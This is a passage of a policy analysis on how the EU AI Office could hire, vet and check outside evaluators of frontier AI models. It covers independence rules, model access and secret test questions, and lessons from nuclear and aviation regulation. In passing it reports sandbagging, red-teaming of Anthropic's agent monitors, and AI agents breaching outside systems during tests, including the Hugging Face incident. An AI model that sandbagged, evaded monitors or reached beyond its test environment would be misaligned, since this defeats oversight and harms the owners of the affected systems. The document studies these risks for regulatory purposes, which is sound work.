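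Suppose the Commission wants to evaluate a model from a fictional company, Northlight, in January 2027. It considers four candidates:

- a non-profit whose staff worked inside Northlight as embedded assessors until June 2026;
- a consultancy that resells Northlight's models;
- a public laboratory that receives free computing from Northlight and has done two earlier evaluations for the Commission;
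- an engineer who left Northlight 14 months ago and still owns shares in it.

The table shows the outcomes under Article 3, then under Uuk's proposal during its transitional period and afterwards. The last column assumes the same gaps in time but a later evaluation. The outcomes under Article 3 are judgements, because the article leaves the decision to the Commission.

| Candidate | Article 3 | Uuk's proposal until August 2028 | Uuk's proposal afterwards |
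|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Probably unsuitable | Eligible if it has no current ties | Excluded |
| Consultancy | Almost certainly unsuitable | Excluded | Excluded |
| Public laboratory | Possible if it gives up the computing | Excluded until it gives up the computing | Excluded for 12 months after giving it up |
| Engineer | Possible if she sells her shares | Eligible if she sells her shares | Excluded for 12 months after selling her shares |

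The non-profit's agreement with Northlight ended about seven months before the evaluation, so the Commission must consider it. The agreement would count as a contract even if Northlight paid nothing. The non-profit might also hope to work with Northlight again, and Northlight might not invite it back after a harsh finding. If the non-profit were evaluating a different company's model, the Northlight agreement would still count under Article 3, but the Commission could reasonably give it less weight.

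The consultancy could assign staff who have never worked with Northlight, but the firm would still lose money if the model left the market. If the consultancy sells AI systems under its own name, it might also be a provider itself and would then struggle to show independence from "any" provider. The problem may affect many of the large consultancies that bid for government work.

The public laboratory has no customers to please, but the free computing is a shared resource. If the laboratory had to buy its own computing, the Commission might need to pay more for the evaluation. Its two earlier appointments could help it, since officials would know the quality of its work, but they might also ask how much of its income comes from the Commission.

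The engineer's job ended two months before the minimum look-back period begins. The Commission may look further back, and should probably find out whether she worked on the model or an earlier version of it. Her shares are a current interest regardless of when she left. If she had never owned shares, her old job would not exclude her under Uuk's later rules, but the Commission would have to consider it because the model comes from her former employer. Under the medicines agency's three-year period, she would probably face restrictions whether or not she had owned shares.

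Until August 2028, Uuk's proposal is therefore more lenient than Article 3 on past ties. A researcher who left Northlight the previous week could evaluate its model if she had no remaining ties to the company. Uuk would accept this to bring company staff into evaluation, then tighten the rules once more independent evaluators exist. The trade-off is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the restriction on later jobs, without which the researcher could evaluate her former employer's model and then return to her old job.

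### Scoring the evaluators that companies hire

The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators that AI companies hire, and this system has its own independence requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the scientific panel and the Commission's own independent experts from this work.

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with its proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's October report on the workshop, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were generally positive but asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

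An independence score can distinguish a small past contract from a large current one better than a yes or no can. But if the Office adds it to an expertise score, with each out of ten, an evaluator with nine for expertise and three for independence gets the same total as one with six for each. A minimum independence score would prevent expertise from making up for a serious conflict.

The two sets of rules may also work against each other. An evaluator with a good score should find it easier to win work from AI companies, but each new contract counts against it if the Commission wants to appoint it as an independent expert during the following year. The Office may help build a larger group of skilled evaluators but find that many of them are too close to providers to work on its own investigations.

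### When few qualified people have no ties

The best argument against strict rules is that they could leave nobody competent to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. Uuk also accepts that experience at an AI company can be useful. Someone who has trained advanced models knows which settings make them perform badly and which questions a company would prefer not to answer.

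Suppose ten organisations worldwide can test AI models for biological risks, and seven have worked for a provider in the past year. A strict 12-month exclusion rule would leave three. If the AI Office needed an evaluation at short notice, all three might be busy. It would then have to delay the evaluation or hire a less capable tester, who could miss a dangerous capability through weak elicitation. The resulting finding would be as wrong as one from a skilled tester who held back to please a company.

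The shortage of experts is a good reason to be flexible about past jobs, because people cannot change where they used to work. It is a much weaker defence of current business ties. An engineer can sell her shares or wait a year before going back to a provider, and a consultancy can choose between reselling a model and judging it. The shortage also shouldn't stop anyone from disclosing a tie. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should report.

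Disclosure has limits, however. Officials who learn that a tester has worked for Northlight may trust a low score less, but they cannot tell how much higher it would have been with a different tester, and they still have to decide whether to use it.

For assessments under the code of practice, the think tank interface recommended requiring a third-party assessor unless a company could not find a qualified one within four weeks. The Commission could apply a similar rule to independence, accepting an evaluator with recent ties only after searching for one without them. A record of whom it approached would help if a company or campaign group challenged the choice. In an emergency, the search would have to be much shorter.

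Bak-Coleman describes a rule of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology that lets an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A similar rule for AI evaluations could let a former Northlight engineer suggest prompts and tools, where her knowledge is most valuable, while people without ties set the threshold and interpret the score. She could still influence the result by leaving out the most effective prompt, so another tester should be free to add their own methods.

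Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The paper also suggests research into assigning evaluators at random, which would make it harder for them to seek favour with a company they expect to test. Random assignment works best with a large group of evaluators. If only three can test for biological risks, each can expect about a third of those evaluations, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with every developer.

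The Commission could also use some of these methods for its tender contractors. It could ask for a fresh declaration of interests whenever it assigns a test or a threshold, and give the task to another member of the consortium if the contractor's ties to a developer are too close. For example, if SecureBio had recently tested the same model for OpenAI, another of the six organisations on the chemical and biological team could check its questions and grading.

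## Access to models, secrecy and safe testing

An independent evaluator can still miss a dangerous capability if it can only query the model through a chat window. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. It found that evaluators often get little of any of them.

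### From prompts to internal records

Access to a model ranges from what a customer has to full control of its inner workings. Some risks also depend on how a company runs its models, and outsiders can judge that only from the company's own systems and records, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
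|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Whether the product gives harmful help with its safeguards on |
| Black-box | Send prompts before release, sometimes with safety filters off | That a capability exists, if a test finds it |
| Grey-box | Train the model further and see the probability of each possible next word | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do |
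| White-box | Read and change the model's internal states | Whether the model may be hiding abilities or behaviour |
| Internal systems and records | Inspect monitoring tools, logs and incident reports, and question staff | Whether the company's own safeguards work in practice |

With black-box access, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate an answer's probability directly, but only if the evaluator has thought to look for that answer.

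Grey-box evaluators can also train the model on their own data to bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. This is especially useful if customers will be able to train it too. White-box access is deeper and helps evaluators detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. But the evidence for white-box methods comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted these methods on a closed commercial model.

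Information about a model can change how its score should be interpreted. If a company's standing instructions tell the model to refuse chemistry questions, a low chemistry score may reflect those instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. A company can also share its own test results, in more or less detail. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full internal reports would have let METR check this.

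Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot write new ones or repeat a failed run. Deeper access makes up for some of the lost time, since evaluators who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer attempts. Extra documents help less because evaluators have little time to read them.

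The code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each matched to a phrase in the code:

- **AL1 ("best practice")** combines black-box access with basic information. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2 ("the state of the art")** combines grey-box access with more detailed information, for a model with a significant jump in capability.
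- **AL3 ("more innovative")** combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

Even AL1 gives an evaluator more access than a customer has, including to versions of the model that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The paper argues that companies could offer AL2 now. But it bases its levels on what companies have disclosed about past evaluations, and a company could interpret the code differently.

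### What the Commission can demand

Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the European Commission ask for more than AL3 contains when it uses its power to evaluate a model. The Commission can request the model's source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to change the system's state during an interaction. It can also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees, and for access beyond that.

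The Commission must specify what it wants, under what conditions and by when. It can also set minimum speeds so that a company can't grant access too slow for a proper test. The request has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so an official who only wants to run the 200 questions about the electricity grid would probably struggle to justify taking a copy of the weights. A company that fails to provide access risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act.

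The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logs that could record the Commission's tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the company could read every question and work out what officials suspect. But logs also protect the company, and Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails to show what evaluators did with their access. The Commission could keep its own record and let the company inspect it after the case, but it would still struggle to verify that a large company had turned off every log.

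Deciding where to run the test involves a similar trade-off. Running it on the company's servers keeps the model's weights safe but exposes the questions to the company. The questions stay safe if the test runs on the contractor's servers, but the contractor then has to protect the weights, which are one of the company's most valuable assets.

These powers belong to the Commission, so a contractor shares them only if the Commission appoints it as an independent expert. Without an appointment, it has no right under Article 2 to log in to the model.

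Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, suitable information security protocols. This wording should allow a small research group to work in another organisation's secure facility. The expert must maintain those protocols throughout the appointment and keep what it learns confidential. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, it must also delete data it no longer needs for the work.

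The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step, including a request for access, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Court proceedings can extend the limit. The Commission may therefore need to store test transcripts securely for a decade or more in case a company challenges them.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an evaluator that held the weights of an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

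### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to two of the most capable models of 2026. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch but waited more than three months for Anthropic's Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic previews Mythos and restricts it to vetted institutions |
| Late May | Anthropic proposes giving ENISA access |
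| 1 June | The Commission confirms "productive meetings" with Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and already has Astra |

*L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) gives the launch date of Astra. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* carried the Commission's June statement, and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) carried its September confirmation. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, starting from the release to selected partners.

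Anthropic and the White House both contributed to the delay. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) described months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. The talks became harder when the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' position remained uncertain.

ENISA's access also did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. According to a person familiar with the matter, AISI did not get that version either, although it had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Both agencies may therefore have been assessing a model that its developer had already improved.

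Article 2 might have shortened the wait, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August, two months into the negotiations. Since then, the Commission has been able to set a deadline and fine a company that misses it. However, the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and a company that had offered a model only to selected partners might argue that it had not placed the model on that market. American export restrictions could also leave a company unable to obey the Commission without breaking US law.

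Agencies also take time to reach an official judgement after they get access to a model. In its 2026 assessment, ENISA kept the EU's cyber threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July, before it had received either model. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reported in November that the agency was still evaluating AI's impact before including it in the rating.

### Secret tests and the right to see the evidence

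A developer that obtains the questions in a test for dangerous capabilities has a reason to make its model do badly on them. It could train the model to refuse or fail those questions while leaving the ability intact, and the model would then wrongly appear safe in the next evaluation.

A company facing a large fine needs to examine the evidence against it. A few wrongly marked answers can move a model across a threshold, and the company cannot find those mistakes without seeing the questions and how the answers were marked.

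Articles 8 and 9 of the 2026 regulation are meant to protect both interests. The company receives redacted copies of the documents that the European Commission mentions in its preliminary findings. The outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the company names can see complete documents, but may use them only for that case and related proceedings, and may not show them to anyone who has not signed the terms. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents on its premises.

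An outside expert might therefore discover that the marking guide has the wrong answer to question 112 and raise it with the Commission. But the expert could not describe the question to the engineers who built the model, and they may be the only people able to explain why the model answered as it did. The expert has a week after gaining access to ask the Commission for a version that the company may see, or for permission to add another named specialist.

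In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from these outside experts if it decides that disclosure would harm the party that submitted them more than it would help the defence. This rule suits a competitor's trade secrets better than a government test. If the Commission owns the test questions, no outside party submitted them, and a leak would mainly harm future evaluations.

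The Commission could instead treat the questions as its own internal documents, which companies have no right to see. It would then risk losing in court, because judges may give little weight to a score that nobody on the company's side could check. The regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

Article 9 matters most to a contractor that still owns its test. The Commission can set a deadline for the contractor to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each deletion. If the contractor fails to comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose material despite a valid claim, the contractor has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must give reasons and wait at least another week before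 disclosing the material. A contractor would be wise to prepare the redacted version when it delivers the test, since a week is very little time to prepare one during a dispute.

Contractors can also limit the damage by writing more questions than they need. Suppose a contractor writes 400 questions on the electricity grid, splits them at random and uses only half as evidence. If a later model scores 40% on the half that outside experts have seen and 60% on the other half, the 20-point gap is about four times its standard error. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the contractor would have good reason to suspect a leak. Writing the extra questions roughly doubles the cost of writing the test.

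### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors get much of the access that Article 2 describes, but by agreement with the company. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

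In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

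OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators, each with a different task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

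The table compares these arrangements with an expert's appointment under the AI Act.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Expert appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Commission |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | The Commission |
| What if the company refuses access? | METR has no power to compel it | The assessor has no power to compel it | The Commission can impose a fine |
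| Who can redact? | Anthropic, in limited categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | The Commission, under EU confidentiality rules |
| Who may publish? | METR, without prior approval | The assessors, subject to redactions | The Commission; the regulation gives the expert no right to publish |

An appointed expert may therefore see more than METR does but be able to tell the public much less. The secrecy is partly justified, since an expert's findings may become evidence in a case and early publication could be unfair to the company. But if the Commission closes an evaluation without acting, the public may never learn what the expert found.

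METR has unusually broad publication rights, but Anthropic can remove some material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the material Anthropic can remove. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the nature of any deletion and say whether it thinks the deletion was justified. Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval, while those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

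SecureBio is at the lowest level and also works for the Commission on biological risks. If it found something worrying at Anthropic, its agreement with the company might prevent it from telling the AI Office. The Office could ask Anthropic directly under Article 91, but only if it knew what to ask. When the Office assigns work to a contractor, it should therefore find out which confidentiality agreements the contractor has signed and whether they allow it to report to regulators.

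Companies are reluctant to give up control over publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports and said that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

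The companies also discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Such restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could reduce the number of specialists available to governments. Faculty, which AISI hired in 2024 to work on threats to safeguards, is now part of Accenture, and Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator.

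The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. In its call for participants, dated 27 November, the European Commission asks how evaluators could expand the scope of an assessment once it has started, who should resolve disputes about this, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report. It also asks whether reports should indicate if a redaction affects the conclusions. Participants might recommend rotating individual evaluators or requiring them to take a break before moving to another job. The workshop's answers will concern evaluators who work inside companies, but the Commission could also use them in its own terms of appointment.

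### When a model under test reaches outside systems

In 2026, several AI models entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked three organisations, Business Standard reported. OpenAI's models compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, that incident involved more than 700 autonomous agents.

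Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and did not have an overall picture. In November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

Outside testers can also cause such incidents. ITPro reported that Irregular, an AI testing firm, was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A government contractor running cyber tests could make similar mistakes, and would probably be testing models with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

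The 2026 regulation sets security requirements for experts to protect sensitive information, but it has no specific rules on keeping a model under test away from other people's systems. The Commission would need to put those rules in the contract or the terms of appointment.

The contractor should guarantee that the test environment has no working connection to outside systems, and prove it before every run. It should not rely on instructions to the model or on the model treating its targets as simulated. Someone who did not build the environment should check it, because its builders are likely to overlook their own mistakes. The contractor should repeat this check whenever it changes the tools or the network.

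Supervision requires a person with the authority and the technical means to stop a test immediately. An automated alarm can help, but hundreds of agents can act faster than one person can read their records. The contractor also needs its own complete logs, especially if the Commission has told the company to stop logging, because investigators would otherwise have little evidence after an incident.

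The investigation at OpenAI shows how difficult that work can be. METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research spent six days there examining the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report in the same paper on embedded assessments that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A contract should therefore specify who preserves the records, who may examine them and who keeps the model available for further testing.

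It should also specify whom the contractor must warn, and how quickly. The owner of an affected system needs to know first, because it may still be able to limit the damage. The Commission and the model's developer should hear soon afterwards. A confidentiality clause should not delay any of these warnings.

Liability is harder to settle because several parties may have contributed to the damage. Suppose a model escapes a contractor's test environment and corrupts a hospital's records. The hospital might blame the contractor for the faulty environment, the Commission for ordering the test, or the provider for the model's behaviour. If the hospital sought damages from the EU, the parties could argue for years about whether the EU is liable for a contractor's mistake. California has already sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed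 a "loss of control".

The contract can at least set how the Commission and the contractor divide liability. A small non-profit that accepts full liability could go bankrupt after one serious accident and leave the victim uncompensated. If the Commission accepts full liability, the contractor has less reason to pay for careful isolation. A reasonable compromise would make the contractor liable up to the limit of its insurance, with the Commission covering the rest unless the contractor skipped a required check.

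## The expertise governments need to judge contractors' work

If a contractor's liability depends on whether it skipped a required check, someone at the European Commission has to be able to tell whether it did. Similarly, an official who receives a test score of 57% but cannot judge the prompts, the grading or the choice of questions has to trust the contractor. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and they call a buyer that can judge what it has bought an "intelligent customer".

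### What an intelligent customer has to know

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) developed the idea of the "intelligent customer", according to Human Factors 101's *The “Intelligent Customer”*. The current version is in ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors who assess the operators of nuclear sites. An operator must be able to recognise when it needs outside work, specify that work, set standards for it, supervise it, evaluate the result and decide whether to accept it.

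ONR expects the operator's staff to be able to judge a contractor's detailed analysis, but not to be able to do it themselves. If a contractor prepares a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, the staff must be able to check that the contractor used a suitable method and the right data. They must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it where necessary, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. The AI Office could use that last requirement to test its own readiness. An official should be able to explain to a company's lawyers, without the contractor present, why the threshold on the electricity grid test is 60% and what would change at 55%.

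ONR has practical reasons for insisting on this. It says decisions about how to use and manage contractors contributed directly to several accidents and troubled projects, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 and the construction of new reactors in France and Finland.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same idea to regulators. In 2018 the agency replaced *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013) with a broader guide, GSG-12. Under GSG-12, a regulator should know enough to identify a problem, decide whether it needs outside experts, supervise them, and understand and evaluate their advice. The regulator remains fully responsible for any decision it bases on that advice.

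Some of the IAEA's detailed recommendations would apply to AI evaluation contracts almost unchanged. Officials should approve and supervise any contact between the contractor and a company under assessment, so that the company doesn't mistake a contractor's remark for an official demand. They should keep records that let an auditor trace the advice, including how they dealt with disagreements between experts. They should also avoid steering the contractor towards a result. This last rule matters more when officials are experts, because they know which prompts raise a score and could have those prompts left out.

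AI officials may need to know more than nuclear officials do. Jackson and colleagues point out that other safety-critical industries have well-established ways of estimating risk, while AI regulators face a variety of competing approaches. An AI official therefore often has to judge whether a contractor's method was sensible, whereas a nuclear inspector can check whether the contractor followed the accepted one.

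Even established regulators run short of experts. In an undated procurement document, ONR reported that it had too few qualified specialists in human factors (the study of how people's abilities and mistakes affect safety) and that the shortage was impairing its support for inspections. ONR also lets operators count some embedded contractors as part of their intelligent customer capability if they train and work under the operator's own arrangements. The AI Office could similarly borrow an engineer from one evaluator to check another's work. However, ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement, and in a field of a few dozen organisations, the borrowed engineer's employer may soon bid against the firm she is checking.

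A lead contractor can't replace the government's own expertise either. ONR expects firms to oversee their own suppliers, but its supply chain guidance reserves the intelligent customer role for the operator. By the same reasoning, FAR.AI can check Equistamp's engineering on the Commission's chemical and biological lot, but the AI Office itself must still judge the finished test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

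Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work. Under a long-standing system, the FAA authorises some manufacturers' staff to determine on its behalf whether designs comply with the rules.

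An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA office responsible had about 45 people to oversee about 1,500 at Boeing. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the software were adequate. It did not object to delegation itself. During development, Boeing had raised the most that MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change.

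The House transportation committee's September 2020 report was harsher. It found that Boeing had withheld the result of a simulator session in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The certification work had assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not report it. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary had judged that the delegation system was effective and should be improved rather than abolished.

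Congress kept the system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and assigns its own advisers to them. It may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The law also penalises managers who interfere with these employees' work. It authorised money for the FAA to recruit more specialists.

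Like Boeing's representatives, a government's evaluation contractor may know far more about the work than the officials who rely on it. But Boeing paid its representatives and needed the aircraft certified, so they were more like an AI company testing its own model. Boeing's representatives could also make formal findings of compliance, which EU law does not let the Commission's contractors do.

After MCAS changed, important officials had an outdated understanding of the software. This is the part of the story most likely to recur at the AI Office. A contractor that changes the prompts, the tools or the grading model after officials have approved a test plan could leave them with an outdated understanding of the test, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

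### France's separate institute

France kept its nuclear experts apart from the officials they advised for more than two decades. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), with roughly 1,700 staff, carried out research and assessed the safety of plants. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), with about 500, made the decisions. The government proposed merging them in February 2023, but that spring the National Assembly rejected the proposal. Parliament passed a revised version in 2024, and the merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

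Supporters of the merger argued that two organisations should not compete for the same specialists when France was planning to build new reactors and run old ones for longer. They expected a single authority to review files faster, since its experts would work directly with the people drafting decisions. They could also point to the United States, where the nuclear regulator employs many of its own technical reviewers.

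Opponents of the merger, including the many IRSN employees who went on strike, valued the separation between IRSN and the authority. IRSN published its technical opinions, so anyone could see where the authority had departed from them. In a merged body, colleagues might settle the same disagreement in private. Opponents also expected the reorganisation to slow reviews just as the workload grew.

ETSON (2013), the network of European nuclear safety institutes to which IRSN belonged, held that an expert body should avoid tasks likely to lead it to assess its own work. The merger doesn't breach this principle directly, because ASNR does not design reactors. But an expert who has helped draft a decision may find it harder to criticise it later. Parliament tried to preserve some of the old separation by requiring ASNR to distinguish in its internal rules between experts and the staff who prepare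 decisions, and to publish the experts' findings.

Like a contractor, IRSN stood outside the authority, which could reject its advice, but it differed in most other ways. It was a permanent public institute with its own research programme, and it didn't have to win the work again every three years. It also published its opinions, while an AI contractor's report goes to the AI Office and may never be published. The Commission therefore accepts the drawbacks of keeping its experts at a distance without the main public benefit, which is that people can see when the experts and the authority disagree. It could recover some of that benefit by publishing a short note, with the test questions removed, whenever it departs from a contractor's advice.

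### Who works for the assessors

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the strongest technical team of the three main government assessors. It has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May, but that figure probably covers only technical staff. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, a September newspaper commentary. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor included the money in the Budget. Neither source gives the period the money covers.

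That team lets AISI do a great deal without outside help. AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It also builds its own testing software, including Inspect, which other governments, companies and academics use. In spring 2026 its red-teamers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, which is less time than any government would have needed to run a tender.

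AISI still pays for outside subject experts and trial participants, but it cannot buy everything it lacks. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

CAISI has able people but far fewer than AISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The usual comparison, that CAISI has an eighth of AISI's budget, leaves out a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Transformer described CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and identified its head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment.

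The centre can assess models that anyone may download without the developer's involvement. NIST lists evaluations of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. But an expert team can be an intelligent customer only if the people making the decision ask for its opinion. Transformer found that CAISI played only a peripheral role when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, although it had apparently tested the model days earlier. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

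The AI Office's technical strength is the hardest to judge. The Commission has published the Office's total headcount but not how many of its staff can run a test. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Office's enforcement powers began, AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) later invited applications by 8 September for about 40 posts over 2027. It is unclear whether these overlap with the 38.

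The new technology specialists would build benchmarks and carry out evaluations themselves, and the Office is looking for people with knowledge of each of the main risks, from biological weapons to loss of control. Operations specialists could manage its contracts. But the 40 posts also include legal officers and paralegals, and the Commission has not divided the posts among these roles. All the posts depend on the 2027 budget. Applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out many people at British and American evaluators. The first contract lasts a year and can be extended to a total of six years.

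### How officials can check a contractor's work

A small team can't repeat all of a contractor's work, but it can repeat a sample of it. The check that takes the least work is to regrade some of the answers. In the electricity grid example, six wrongly rejected answers out of 200 would have kept the model below the 60% threshold. The chance that officials would find at least one of those six mistakes depends on how many answers they regrade and how they choose them.

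| Answers regraded, chosen at random | Chance of finding at least one of the six mistakes |
|---|---|
| 30 of all 200 | 63% |
| 78 of all 200 | 95% |
| 33 of the 86 marked wrong | 95% |

Officials can get the same assurance for less than half the work by checking only the answers that the grader rejected. They would then miss answers that the grader wrongly accepted, so they should regrade some of the accepted answers too. Finding one mistake is a reason to regrade the rest, because it doesn't show how many others there are.

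Regrading can't show whether the contractor ran the test properly. To check that, officials need to rerun some of the questions on the same version of the model, following the contractor's written instructions. If they can't get similar results, the original score may have depended on something the instructions left out. A model's answers can vary, so officials should ask each question several times before concluding that something is wrong. They should also try a few prompts of their own, because if the contractor's prompts didn't bring out the model's full abilities, rerunning them will understate those abilities again.

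A second contractor can provide a further check. The IAEA lists the need for a second opinion as a reason for hiring outside experts, and recommends seeking one when a regulator cannot verify that an expert is free of conflicts of interest. If the second team uses the same questions, a difference between the two scores suggests an effect of elicitation, grading or chance. If it writes new questions from the same risk model, the difference may also come from the choice of questions. In either case, the second team should not see the first team's prompts or score until it has finished, because it may otherwise stop once it gets a similar score.

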